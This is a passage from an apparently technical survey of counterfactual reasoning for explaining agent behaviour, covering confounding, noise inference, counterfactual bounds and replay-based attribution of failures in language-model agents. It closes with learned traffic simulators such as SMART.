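If vehicle 1 is not braking, the same reasoning gives 0.18. Forcing vehicle 1 to brake does not affect the light, which is still red half the time, so vehicle 0 brakes with probability $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.5$. Forcing vehicle 1 not to brake also gives 0.5. Observing vehicle 1 brake is therefore good evidence that vehicle 0 will brake, even though vehicle 1's braking has no effect on vehicle 0.

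CEMA would wrongly tell the passenger that her car braked because vehicle 1 did. Across its rollouts, the correlation between the two vehicles' braking would be about 0.64. A logistic regression with vehicle 1's braking as its only feature would give it a weight of about 3.0, not far below the 4.4 for the genuine cause in the earlier lane-change example.

The regression goes wrong in this way when something influences both vehicles, varies between rollouts and is missing from the features. If the light was already red at the rollback point and stays red, it is red in every rollout, and the correlation disappears. If the light is included as a feature, the weight on vehicle 1's braking shrinks towards zero, because vehicle 1's braking adds no information about vehicle 0 once the light is known. But a later rollback also holds genuine causes constant, and including the light requires somebody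 to think of it. A model trained on recorded traffic might reproduce the correlation without representing the light, and then overriding vehicle 1 could wrongly make the simulated vehicle 0 brake.

With a sound simulator, overriding vehicle 1 means its braking no longer depends on the light, so AXIS avoids the confounding. In a single pair of runs, one where vehicle 1 brakes and one where it doesn't, there is still a 25 per cent chance that vehicle 0 brakes only in the first.

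### The same luck with a different action

Suppose next that vehicle 0 wants to join a busy lane. It can aim for the gap ahead of a certain car (action $a$) or the gap behind that car (action $b$). Over many attempts, $a$ succeeds with probability 0.5 and $b$ with probability 0.7. Today vehicle 0 chose $a$ and got in. Would it have got in with $b$?

Rerunning the scene with $b$ and new random draws gives a success probability of 0.7. This ignores the success of $a$ today, which may be evidence about today's traffic. To account for it, we can sort all possible occasions into four types: both actions would work, only $a$ would, only $b$ would, or neither would. Let $x$ be the probability that both would work. Since $a$ works half the time, the probability that $b$ would also have worked today is $x/0.5$.

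The success rates limit $x$ to a range but don't determine it. It can't exceed 0.5, because $a$ works no more often than that, and it can't be less than 0.2, because two events with probabilities 0.5 and 0.7 must overlap by at least $0.5 + 0.7 - 1 = 0.2$. The answer therefore lies between $0.2/0.5 = 0.4$ and $0.5/0.5 = 1$.

| How chance connects the two gaps | $x$ | $b$ would have worked, given that $a$ worked | $b$ would have worked, given that $a$ failed |
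|---|---|---|---|
| One gap shrinks as the other grows | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 |
| The gaps are unrelated | 0.35 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Both gaps depend on how patient the drivers are | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 |

Each row is possible. The first row applies if the car between the gaps sometimes drifts back, which widens the gap in front of it and narrows the one behind. The last row is closer to the truth if patient drivers leave room everywhere. Fresh sampling gives the right answer for the individual occasion only when the two gaps are unrelated.

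We can't determine which row is true by counting successes, because vehicle 0 can try only one action on each occasion. This problem, called non-identifiability, affects even a simulator that matches the transition function and the joint policy perfectly, since those specify only the probability of each outcome under each action. Recording the position of the car between the gaps would help, because some of what now counts as chance would become part of the known state.

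### Abduction, action and prediction

Pearl's procedure for answering a strict counterfactual question starts from a structural causal model. For a scene that changes over time, the model has an equation

$$S_{t+1} = f(S_t, A_t, U_t)$$

where $S_t$ is the state, $A_t$ the action and $U_t$ the noise, meaning everything that chance contributes at that step. Once the noise is known, $f$ gives exactly one next state. The procedure then has three steps.

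1. Abduction: infer from the record which values of the noise are still possible, and how probable each one is.
2. Action: replace the action, or whatever else the question changes, with its new value.
3. Prediction: run the equations forward with the inferred noise.

When vehicle 0 joins the lane using $a$, abduction rules out the cases where only $b$ or neither action would have worked. The action step then replaces $a$ with $b$, and the prediction step gives $x/0.5$. AXIS performs the action and prediction steps but skips abduction for everything after its rollback point.

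In *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda*, Buesing, Weber and colleagues (2018) used this procedure to evaluate game-playing policies. They proved that if the model is right, averaging the strict counterfactual answers over many recorded episodes gives the ordinary interventional answer. In each row of the table above, for example, the average over successes and failures of $a$ is 0.7. Methods can therefore disagree about every episode and still agree exactly on average. A simulator that passes a test on averages may still be wrong about the particular drive a passenger asks about.

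The experiments used Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes onto targets, on a 10 by 10 grid. At each step, each square was shown as empty with probability 0.9, which hid most of the board. The game's moves have no randomness, so only the starting layout had to be inferred. When a neural network generated layouts from scratch, many were unsolvable, and the policies' estimated scores were far off. The estimates became more accurate as the network used more of a recorded 50-step episode to infer the layout.

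This is encouraging for simulators that start from recorded scenes, but Buesing and colleagues gave their model the true rules of the game and trained the inference network on the hidden layouts, which nobody could do with the hidden goals of real drivers. They also warn that poor inference can lead to blaming the agent for a bad outcome that the environment caused.

### The Gumbel-max model

Sokoban avoids the problem of the two gaps because its moves are deterministic. When the moves themselves involve chance, someone has to choose a model of how chance works. Oberst and Sontag propose one that works with any set of discrete outcomes. Each outcome $j$ gets a score, which is the logarithm of its probability plus a random number $g_j$, and the outcome with the highest score occurs:

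$$\text{outcome} = \arg\max_j \,(\log p_j + g_j), \qquad g_j = -\log(-\log u_j)$$

Each $u_j$ is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. Each $g_j$ follows a Gumbel distribution, and with these numbers each outcome occurs with exactly its probability $p_j$. To answer a counterfactual question, we keep only the values of $g$ that would have produced the recorded outcome and apply them to the probabilities under the other action.

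In the example of the two gaps, success and failure are equally likely under $a$, so the recorded success must have had the larger random number. Under $b$, success also has the larger probability, 0.7 against 0.3, so its score is higher for every value of $g$ that fits the record. The Gumbel-max model therefore gives a probability of 1 that vehicle 0 would have got in, which is the top of the possible range.

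This result follows from a property that Oberst and Sontag call counterfactual stability. Suppose outcome $i$ occurred. If a different action multiplies the probability of $i$ by at least as much as that of some other outcome $j$, then that action would not have led to $j$. Switching from $a$ to $b$ multiplies the probability of success by $0.7/0.5 = 1.4$ and that of failure by $0.3/0.5 = 0.6$, so an attempt that succeeded under $a$ would also have succeeded under $b$.

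A common way of drawing random outcomes can give strange counterfactual answers. In one example, an action leads to states 1 to 4 with probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2, and the result was state 2. Another action would have given the same states probabilities 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. A program can draw an outcome by laying the probabilities end to end between 0 and 1 and picking a random point. Since the result was state 2, the point must lie between 0.25 and 0.5. With the other action, the same point falls on state 3 if the program lists the states in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, and on state 4 if the order is 1, 2, 4, 3. A programmer who reruns a simulator with the same random numbers may therefore get an answer that depends on the order of a list in the code. Counterfactual stability rules out state 3, which is an odd answer because the other action makes it less likely and leaves the probability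 of state 2 unchanged.

The property is plausible in many settings, but outcome data cannot confirm it. If one gap shrinks as the other grows, the correct answer for vehicle 0 is 0.4, and the Gumbel-max model is badly wrong.

Inferring the noise doesn't repair errors in the transition function either. Oberst and Sontag tested their method on records of 1,000 simulated patients with sepsis, with blood glucose and diabetes status hidden. They learned a model and a new treatment policy from these records. The model predicted that the policy would do better than the simulated doctors, but the policy did worse. The counterfactual estimate was just as optimistic on average, but it also identified the roughly 10 per cent of patients who had died but, according to the model, would probably have lived under the new policy. The full record of one of them showed dangerously low glucose at times when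 the policy would have stopped treatment. An expert reviewing such cases could have found the flaw.

### Bounds over all compatible models

One can report the whole range of answers that the known probabilities permit, instead of choosing a model of chance. The direct way is to generalise the four types of occasion, so that each type lists what would follow from every action in every state, and then search for the probabilities of these types that give the highest and lowest answers. Even with ten states and two actions, there are $10^{20}$ possible types.

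Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, proved that this search is unnecessary in a Markov decision process, a model where one decision-maker acts and the next state depends only on the current state and the action. Let $p$ be the probability of the outcome that occurred, given the action taken, and let $q$ be the probability of the outcome in question under the alternative action. With no further assumptions, the strict counterfactual probability lies between

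$$\max\left(0, \frac{q - (1 - p)}{p}\right) \quad \text{and} \quad \min\left(1, \frac{q}{p}\right)$$

For the two gaps, $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.7$, which again gives a range of 0.4 to 1. If each action succeeded with probability 0.9, the range would be only 0.89 to 1, because how one models chance matters less when a scene has less of it.

Lally and colleagues add two assumptions to narrow the range, counterfactual stability and counterfactual monotonicity. Under monotonicity, observing an outcome can't make it less likely in the alternative world, and not observing a possible outcome can't make it more likely. Monotonicity alone narrows the range for vehicle 0 to between 0.7 and 1, and stability reduces it to exactly 1. The two assumptions had less effect in the test environments, where the average width of the range fell from 0.100 to 0.082 in a fairly predictable grid world and from 0.646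 to 0.552 in a less predictable one. These averages leave out transitions with an upper bound of zero, so they don't count the outcomes that an assumption rules out completely.

The probabilities usually come from limited data. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) extends the bounds to probabilities known only to lie within an interval. If we know only that $a$ succeeds with probability 0.45 to 0.55 and $b$ with probability 0.65 to 0.75, the range for vehicle 0 without further assumptions widens to about 0.22 to 1.

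The formulas require a limited set of discrete states and no hidden influences. A traffic scene has continuous positions, hidden goals and several decision-makers, so anyone applying the formulas to CEMA's or AXIS's problem would have to simplify the problem heavily.

### Which actions were responsible

Inferring the noise also makes it possible to ask which of an agent's own actions led to a bad outcome. Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, look for the best alternative sequence that differs from the recorded one in at most $k$ actions. They assume a Gumbel-max model and work backwards from the end of the episode. Let $h(s, r, c)$ be the best expected reward over the last $r$ steps, starting in state $s$ with $c$ changes still available. Then $h(s, r, c)$ is the larger of

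$$R(s, a_{\text{rec}}) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a_{\text{rec}})\, h(s', r-1, c)$$

and

$$\max_{a \neq a_{\text{rec}}} \Big[ R(s, a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, h(s', r-1, c-1) \Big]$$

The first expression keeps the recorded action $a_{\text{rec}}$, and the second uses up one change. $R$ is the reward, and $P$ is the counterfactual transition probability, which accounts for what can be inferred from the record about the noise at that step. Computing time grows in proportion to $k$, whereas the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with episode length. Tsirtsis and colleagues applied the method to synthetic data and records of cognitive behavioural therapy.

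Lally and colleagues (2026) replace the Gumbel-max model with the worst case within the bounds, and find the smallest number of action changes that would still have achieved a given expected reward. The Gumbel-max model often underestimated this number. In one grid-world run that ended in a fire, changing a single action kept most of the alternative paths out of the fire, but none reached the goal. With two changes, over 60 per cent reached it. The number of actions held responsible therefore depends on whether one thinks the agent should have avoided the fire or reached the goal.

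When several agents are involved, one can also ask how much each contributed. The method of Triantafyllou and colleagues splits an action's effect between the agents' later choices and the state of the world, then divides each of these two parts further.

It divides the agents' part among them using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages what each agent adds over all the orders in which the agents could join. Suppose that if vehicle 0 had stayed in its lane, the reactions of vehicles 2 and 3 together would have raised the probability of a collision by 0.3. The increase would have been 0.1 if only vehicle 2 had reacted, and zero if only vehicle 3 had. Vehicle 2 adds 0.1 if it joins first and 0.3 if it joins second, so its share is 0.2. Vehicle 3 adds nothing if it joins first and 0.2 if it joins second, so its share is 0.1. The two shares add up to the full increase of 0.3.

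The method divides the state's part of the effect among the time steps, crediting each step by how much learning its noise would reduce the uncertainty about that part. If no uncertainty remains, the method cannot make this division and gives only the total.

Triantafyllou and colleagues demonstrated the method in the sepsis simulator and in a grid world where a language model instructs two trained agents. To obtain single numbers, they assume noise monotonicity. This property is compatible with any set of transition probabilities and policies and restricts only the counterfactuals, so it can't be tested with data. The sepsis figures given earlier, both the total effect and its two shares, depend on this assumption.

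### Hidden goals and hidden vehicles

In traffic, the other agents' goals are also hidden, so they must be inferred along with the noise. Unlike noise, a goal persists, so the whole record can provide evidence about it.

Suppose that at the rollback point vehicle 1 is equally likely to turn right or drive straight on, and that it brakes with probability 0.9 if it is going to turn and 0.1 if it isn't. Once it has braked, the probability that it will turn is 0.9, and once it has turned, the probability that turning was its goal is 1. The passenger asks whether her car would have been delayed if it had stayed in its lane. If the simulator samples vehicle 1's goal afresh, vehicle 1 drives straight on in half the rollouts, and the delay seems about as likely as not. If the simulator infers the goal from the whole record, vehicle 1 slows for its turn in nearly every rollout, and the delay is almost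 certain.

The simulator can't replay what vehicle 1 did later, because some of that may have been a reaction to the lane change, which doesn't happen in the counterfactual. It has to infer vehicle 1's goal, for example by working out which destination would make the observed driving sensible, and then let vehicle 1's policy pursue that goal in the changed scene. The policy of the ego vehicle, vehicle 0, must not receive the inferred goal, because vehicle 0 had to decide without it.

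The same applies to vehicles that the ego couldn't see. If a car comes out from behind a building ten seconds after the ego stopped, an investigator can infer that it was probably there when the ego stopped, and the rerun should include it. In AXIS, the scene description given to the language model omits any vehicle that the ego had not observed by the time of the question, so the model would have to guess that the vehicle existed and test the guess with an `add` query.

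### When fresh sampling is good enough

Whether skipping abduction makes an explanation wrong depends on how predictable the action was. In the earlier lane-change example, vehicle 0 changes lanes with probability 0.9 if vehicle 1 brakes and 0.1 if it doesn't. Suppose vehicle 1 braked and vehicle 0 changed lanes. Fresh sampling gives a probability of 0.1 that vehicle 0 would have changed lanes even if vehicle 1 hadn't braked. With $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.1$, the strict counterfactual probability is between 0 and 0.11. The explanation is that vehicle 0 changed lanes because vehicle 1 braked, whichever model of chance is correct.

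Removing a vehicle and rerunning the scene can mislead when the original action was unlikely. Suppose vehicle 0 changed lanes although vehicle 1 never braked, which happens one time in ten, and a distant vehicle 2 had no influence on it. If AXIS removes vehicle 2 and reruns the scene, vehicle 0 stays in its lane with probability 0.9, and the language model may conclude that vehicle 2 caused the lane change. Someone who knew only that the probability of a lane change is 0.1 both with and without vehicle 2 could not rule this out, because the probability that removing vehicle 2 would have prevented this lane change could then be anything from 0 to 1. Rerunning the scene with nothing changed would expose the mistake, since vehicle 0 would usually stay in its lane then too. Such cases may be common, because passengers probably ask most often about behaviour that surprised them.

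There is still a good case for fresh sampling. If people look for causes that carry over to other situations, as Quillien and Lucas argue, then a passenger who wants to know what to expect from her car tomorrow is helped more by learning what usually makes it change lanes than by an explanation that depends on one afternoon's chance events. Fresh sampling also needs no untestable assumption about how chance works.

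However, the psychological evidence supports a compromise. CEMA in effect sets the stability parameter $s$, the probability of keeping what actually happened, to 1 for everything before the rollback point and 0 after it, whereas the values fitted to people's judgements lie in between. Buesing and colleagues proved that, if the model is correct, inferring some of the noise from the record and drawing the rest afresh still gives the correct average over episodes. A simulator could therefore imitate people's judgements by keeping each inferred chance factor with probability $s$. With $s = 0.73$, the best-fitting value in Quillien and Lucas, the answer for vehicle 0 and the two gaps would lie between 0.48 and 0.92, depending on how the gaps are statistically related.

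The case for strict counterfactuals is strongest when someone has to assign blame. In a malpractice suit, as Oberst and Sontag note, the claimant must show that the injury would not have occurred "but for" the breach of care. Suppose a doctor gave treatment $a$, which saves half of such patients, when she should have given $b$, which saves 70 per cent, and the patient died. A civil court typically asks whether $b$ would more likely than not have saved him. Fresh sampling puts the probability that it would have at 0.7, which favours the claimant, while the Gumbel-max model puts it at 0.4, which favours the doctor. The survival rates are compatible with any probability from 0.4 to 1, so an expert witness who knows only these rates can't settle the matter.

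## Rerunning the real environment with the real policies

The simplest simulator is the program in which the episode took place. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, agents learn by trial and error inside an environment, a program that computes each next state and everyone's rewards. Training produces a policy for each agent. If the action to explain happened in that same environment, the environment's code is the transition function and the trained policies are the joint policy, so neither needs approximating. This is why Gyevnár and colleagues expect most such environments to be suitable for AXIS. If a car trained in a simulator and then drove on a real road, the simulator only approximates the road.

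### Saving and restoring a moment

The table lists what a program must save to restart from step $t$, both for driving and for the systems of language models discussed later in this section.

| What to save | Driving environment | Language-model agents |
|---|---|---|
| The world | Positions, headings, speeds, traffic lights, the clock | Files, databases, browser sessions |
| Each agent's memory | Past observations, inferred goals, the internal state of its network | Its message history and notes |
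| Unfinished actions | A lane change that is half complete | Tool calls that are still waiting for a reply |
| The policies | Network weights and planner settings | Model version, instructions, sampling settings |
| Chance | The position in every stream of random numbers | The same, including the streams used to pick words |

The last row is easy to get wrong. A computer's random numbers come from a fixed sequence determined by a starting number called the seed. Saving the seed isn't enough, because restoring the program also requires its position in the sequence.

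Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, measured what happens when the saved state omits the position in the random sequence. They used a test environment in which an agent's tool calls fail at random, and replaced the agent with a fixed script that retries failed calls. At 24 moments they saved the state, restored an identical copy in a new process with the original seed, and let the script continue. Of the 24 continuations, 9 differed from the original run when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and 20 differed when tools failed 20 per cent of the time. They differed because the restored runs started again from the beginning of the random sequence. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp also saved the position, every difference disappeared.

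Detecting the problem requires comparing a restored run with the original, step by step. Two obvious checks would have missed it. Five copies restored from the same moment always matched each other, because they all started from the same wrong position. The final results also matched the original in every case, because the script kept retrying until it succeeded.

Some environments can't load a saved state. A program can instead start from the beginning and repeat the recorded actions up to step $t$. This also reproduced the original continuation in all 24 cases. But if the policies and the environment share one random-number stream, repeating the actions without calling the policies skips the policies' draws, and the stream again ends up in the wrong position.

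### Why the same seed can give different luck

Even restoring the random-number stream exactly may not hold chance fixed once somebody changes the scene. Suppose the program draws one random number per vehicle at each step, in order, and vehicle 2 brakes if its number is below 0.1. In the recorded run, vehicle 1 gets 0.62 and vehicle 2 gets 0.08, so vehicle 2 brakes. If we remove vehicle 1 and rerun the step, vehicle 2 gets the first number, 0.62, and doesn't brake. It looks as if vehicle 1 made vehicle 2 brake, although vehicle 2 may never have seen vehicle 1.

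The remedy is to give every source of chance, including each vehicle, its own stream of random numbers, and to tie each number to a particular step. Vehicle 2 then gets 0.08 at this step whether or not vehicle 1 exists. Using the same numbers in both runs also makes small comparisons more reliable. In the earlier example of the unrecorded traffic light, giving the light and each driver separate streams, and reusing those streams in both runs, would eliminate the 25 per cent chance of a misleading pair of runs.

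A program's random numbers can also be read directly, so a strict counterfactual doesn't require inferring them. The code determines how those numbers produce outcomes, so the answer is unique, although it may still depend on the order of a list in the code, as in the earlier example.

### Odd behaviour in unfamiliar states

Suppose vehicle 0's policy trained only in heavy traffic. We remove vehicle 1, which leaves the road empty, and vehicle 0 stops. If the simulator runs the real policy, the real car would also stop on an empty road, and its developers should know that. If the simulator uses a learned model of the policy instead, vehicle 0 may have stopped only because the model had no examples of empty roads, and the real car might have driven on.

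A correct result can still lead to a wrong explanation. The test shows that vehicle 0 would not have changed lanes without vehicle 1. A language model given this result might generate the explanation that vehicle 1 was in the way, when in fact the policy fails on an empty road.

The rerun also has to start from a situation that could have arisen. If we move vehicle 1 but leave vehicle 0's memory of vehicle 1's old position, the real policy responds to a history that could not have happened. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe the same problem in language-model agents. Deleting an error from the history an agent reads, but leaving the damage in the database, gives the agent a combination no real run would produce.

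### Systems of language-model agents

In many newer multi-agent systems, the agents are language models that search the web, run code, use business software and write messages to each other. Their policies are easy to call again, since sending the same model the same messages gives another draw from the same distribution. Their environment is harder to restore, because a program can reset a test database but can't bring back a web page that has since changed or undo an email's effect on a customer.

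Recorded tool replies are useful only while the rerun makes the same requests as the original run, and it may soon stop doing so. In a small trial with conversational agents, Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that 52 of 56 regenerated calls had diverged from the recording.

Exact repetition may also be impossible when another company runs the model. In the same trial, the researchers sent identical requests with identical seeds to a hosted model, and none of the four pairs of replies they could compare matched. The researchers' own server reproduced all 34 calls. Four pairs is very little evidence, but there is a known reason to expect mismatches. Rounding errors vary with the hardware and with how many requests a server processes together, so replies can differ even when the model always picks its most likely word.

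The alternative is to resample many times. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) resamples one step of a run from the same policy, lets the agent continue, and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts. Shah tested the method on synthetic examples with known causes.

### Holding a language model's sampling fixed

Anyone who controls the model's sampler can also change one token, which is a word or part of a word, and generate the rest of the output with the original random numbers. A language model writes one token at a time. The network gives every possible next token a probability, and the sampler uses these probabilities to pick one at random. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) makes this kind of change possible by using the Gumbel-max model from the previous section as the sampler and storing the state of the random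 number generator at each token.

In their illustration, a model generates an answer giving its favourite colour as blue, the colour of the sea. If they change "blue" to "purple" and keep the random numbers, the answer continues by calling it the colour of lavender. In an ordinary rerun, it continues by thanking the user for asking. Reusing the seed would not be enough, because everything up to "purple" is now part of the input. The first random number would be used for the token after "purple" rather than for the first token of the answer, as in the original run.

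Usually nobody has stored the generator's states, so *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) infers the random numbers from the finished text, a step called abduction. Many sets of numbers fit the text, so the method gives a range of possible alternative texts. It also needs the model's probabilities for all tokens, which in practice limits it to models one can run oneself or those with unusually detailed output.

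This approach has a further weakness for agents. As *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out, it always makes the recorded token more likely than a fresh draw would. Suppose an agent chose option B over option A when each had a probability of 0.5, and a change to its history lowers the probability of B to 0.3. With the inferred random numbers, the agent still chooses B with probability $0.3/0.5 = 0.6$. That is reasonable if B still means the same thing, but if the new history lists the options in a different order, the method favours the letter B even though it now stands for a different action.

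### Finding the decisive error by replay

Much of the work on rerunning language-model agents is about finding which agent caused a failure, and at which step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines the decisive error as the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Its benchmark, Who&When, contains failures from 127 systems, with 184 annotated tasks.

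The definition is counterfactual, but the labels come from three experts who read the logs without rerunning anything. This took each of them between 23 and 31 hours, and they were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their labels. Given the whole log at once, GPT-4o named the same agent as the experts in 53.5 per cent of cases. It picked the same step most often when it read the log one step at a time, but only in 14.2 per cent of cases, compared with about 12 per cent for random guessing.

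The definition also assumes that after the correction, all later actions become correct. A rerun with the real policies doesn't need this assumption. Suppose one agent opens the wrong file at step 2, and another would have misread even the right file at step 6. Under the definition, step 2 is the decisive error. In a rerun, no single step is decisive. Correcting step 2 alone doesn't help, because the second agent still misreads the file, and correcting step 6 alone doesn't help either.

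In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used reruns instead of experts to choose which step to label. A language model that has seen the correct solution goes through a failed run from the beginning and proposes a small correction at each step. The system reruns everything after the correction and labels the first step whose correction leads to success. They also damage a step in successful runs and label that step if the rerun fails. They used the resulting labelled runs, more than 2,000 in all, to train a model with 8 billion parameters. On the part of Who&When that comes from a hand-built system, this model chose the same step as the experts in 20.7 per cent of cases, slightly more often than much larger models.

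Labels made in this way have two weaknesses. First, the correcting model has access to the solution, and although it is instructed not to reveal all of it, a correction may still contain a hint. Second, a rerun may succeed by luck, and *AgenTracer*'s published algorithm reruns each correction only once. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites another dataset in which rerunning failed runs without guidance repaired 6.9 per cent of them. If each rerun had that chance of succeeding by luck, a search through ten harmless steps would find a false "decisive error" with probability $1 - 0.931^{10}$, or about 51 per cent.

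Canale and Soulis designed their own benchmark to avoid both problems. A language-model agent handles refunds, product recalls and stock for a simulated online shop. When it fails, a second model reads the log and names one step and one replacement action. The program restores the shop to the moment before that step, checks that every earlier observation recurs exactly, and carries out the replacement. The original agent then continues by itself, in five separate runs. The program also removes free-text explanations from the replacement action, so the second model can't easily pass advice to the agent.

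To subtract luck, they run a placebo, in which the agent repeats its original action at the same step and then continues five times. With $Y_j = 1$ if continuation $j$ succeeds and 0 if it fails, the score for replacing action $a_t$ with $a'$ is

$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t, a') - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t, a_t)$$

Picking steps at random and changing nothing still led to success in 27.7 per cent of continuations, which without a placebo would look like a modest ability to repair failures. Subtracting the placebo result brought the score down to −0.6 points. Grok 4.7 scored highest of the 13 models, with 51.3 points on 62 failures, but none of the differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

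A replay can show that changing a given step would probably have prevented a failure, but not that this step was the only cause. In one of the failures, the agent sent a customer an incomplete email at step 43. Replacing the email led to success in all five continuations, compared with one in five for the placebo. Making the agent look up a certain order at step 34 led to success in three out of five, compared with none for the placebo. The shop has only one agent, so the benchmark doesn't test how a correction spreads through a team.

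### When the model or the world has changed

If a provider has updated its model since the failure, a rerun tests the new policy. If correcting step 12 then raises the success rate from 10 to 80 per cent, the correction helps the new model from that point on. It may not have helped the old model, and the result is weak evidence of why the old model failed.

Rerunning the unchanged step can reveal such an update, but one recorded run gives little to compare with. If the recorded action never appears in 20 reruns, the model may have changed, or the old model may have done something unusual. Even an action that the current model takes 14 per cent of the time would be missing from about one in every twenty sets of 20 reruns. Developers who expect to investigate failures should keep a copy of the model if they can. If they can't, they could rerun important steps many times while the original model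 is still available, and keep the results.

Similar caution applies when another language model imitates a website, a tool or a customer. The agents' policies may still be real, but the transition function, or one participant's policy, is now an approximation. CausalFlow, a method that Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe, goes further and predicts what follows a corrected step when it cannot execute that step. If the correction is a better search query and the original search engine's results are no longer available, the imitating model has to generate made-up results, and whether the correction "works" depends on them. However, if the customer in the original run was a language model, calling the same model again is a genuine rerun.

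## Learning a model of joint trajectories from recorded data

Traffic on a public road can't be rerun. After a real drive, the ego vehicle's planner may still be available as code, but the other drivers' policies are not, and the best evidence about them is recorded traffic. A trajectory model learns from such recordings to assign probabilities to the future joint states of a scene, and sampling from it gives rollouts.

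Suppose recording $j$ consists of a short history $h^j$, a map $M^j$ and the joint states that followed, $s^j_{1:T}$. Training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to make the recorded futures as probable as possible:

$$\max_\theta \sum_j \log p_\theta(s^j_{1:T} \mid h^j, M^j) = \max_\theta \sum_j \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(s^j_t \mid s^j_{1:t-1}, h^j, M^j)$$

This is the maximum-likelihood objective. The right-hand side splits each future into steps, with each step depending on all the earlier ones. For example, suppose vehicle 1 braked in 60 of 100 similar recordings. A model that gives braking the probability $q$ has a total log-likelihood of $60 \ln q + 40 \ln(1-q)$, which is highest at $q = 0.6$. With enough data, training therefore pushes the model towards the real frequencies, which CEMA's comparison of causes depends on.

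Each factor combines the agents' observations and choices with the world's response, and recorded positions show only the combined result. A model whose errors in policies and physics cancel out therefore scores the same on the objective as a model that gets both right.

### Three designs

| Design | Overriding an agent midway | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Separate models of the dynamics and of each policy | Swap that agent's policy for another | Somebody has to recover each agent's actions and observations from the recordings |
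| One model that moves all agents forward a step at a time | Replace that agent's step before computing the next one | The other agents respond one step late |
| One model that produces whole futures at once | Cut the future short and generate a new one | The other agents may respond before the override happens |

With separate models, one learns the transition function from examples of states, actions and next states, and each policy by behaviour cloning, which means training it to imitate recorded choices. In traffic, learning the transition function is often unnecessary. Zhang, Karkus and colleagues (2024), in *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models*, assume a known, deterministic function that moves each vehicle according to its own action, and learn only the joint policy. Such a function has no contact forces, so vehicles that collide simply overlap and keep moving,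 and anything simulated after the collision is meaningless.

Separate policies are also useful for explanation because the real ego planner can replace the learned one. A step-by-step joint model allows the same substitution, as long as the user can overwrite the ego vehicle's position after every step.

Models that produce whole futures come mostly from motion forecasting. Many of them output a few candidate paths for each vehicle, with a probability for each path. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *SMART*, object that memory limits fix the number of candidates in advance and that the framework ignores how the vehicles' future motions affect each other. The second objection doesn't apply equally to all models that produce whole futures. Diffusion models, which turn random noise into trajectories by repeated small corrections, can generate all vehicles' paths together. Wu and colleagues write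 that diffusion models capture only each vehicle's own distribution, but Pei, Shi and Shen (2025), in *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, say they model the joint distribution but are slow and weak on interactions. Neither team is neutral, because both build step-by-step models, an alternative to diffusion.

### Why independent predictions lose reactions

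Suppose two vehicles approach a point where two lanes merge. In half of the recordings vehicle 0 goes first and vehicle 1 waits, and in the other half the order is reversed. A model that predicts each vehicle's path separately correctly learns that each goes first half the time. But when it samples the two paths independently, both vehicles go first and crash in a quarter of the rollouts, and both wait in another quarter.

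Better individual predictions won't fix this, because each one is already right. They also won't help with a what-if question. A model that predicts each vehicle separately may use vehicle 1's recorded past when it predicts vehicle 0, so deleting vehicle 1 from the past can change the prediction. But what vehicle 1 does after the restart has no effect on vehicle 0, which changes lanes equally often whether vehicle 1 brakes hard or speeds away.

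Step-by-step models also choose each vehicle's next movement independently, but only for one short step, after which each vehicle's new position becomes input for the others. Suppose each of the two waiting vehicles sets off with probability 0.1 in each half-second step. When the deadlock ends, they set off together in about 5 per cent of cases ($0.01/0.19$), and either can still brake at the next step.

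Most entries in the first year of the main competition for traffic simulators nevertheless adapted models that predict each agent separately (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023, *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*). Step-by-step models have since taken the top places in the rankings.

### SMART: turning motion into tokens

SMART represents traffic much as a language model represents text, with short movements in place of words. Several of the highest-ranked simulators of 2025 and 2026 are fine-tuned versions of it. *ReactSim-Bench* tested SMART with and without outside control of the self-driving car.

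To build the vocabulary, Wu and colleagues cut the recorded motion of all road users into half-second pieces and group similar pieces together. One representative of each group becomes a motion token, and the public version has 2,048 tokens. A token might represent moving 9.7 metres forward and 0.2 metres to the left while turning slightly left. Eight seconds of driving by one vehicle is a sequence of 16 tokens.

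Replacing real motion with the nearest token introduces a rounding error. Suppose a car moves 10 metres every half-second, and the nearest tokens cover 9.7 and 10.2 metres. Choosing the 10.2-metre token every time would put the car 3.2 metres too far ahead after eight seconds. Wu and colleagues avoid this by measuring each new movement from where the previous token left the car. After the first token, the car is at 10.2 metres and must move 9.8 metres to reach 20, so the nearest token is now the 9.7-metre one, which takes it to 19.9.

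SMART also represents the map as tokens. It divides roads into pieces of at most five metres and matches each piece to one of 1,024 road tokens. This loses some detail about the shape of the road but helps the model in unfamiliar places. When Wu and colleagues trained the model on the nuPlan dataset and tested it on Waymo data, road tokens raised the score for staying on the map from 0.603 to 0.724. When they both trained and tested it on Waymo data, road tokens lowered the score slightly.

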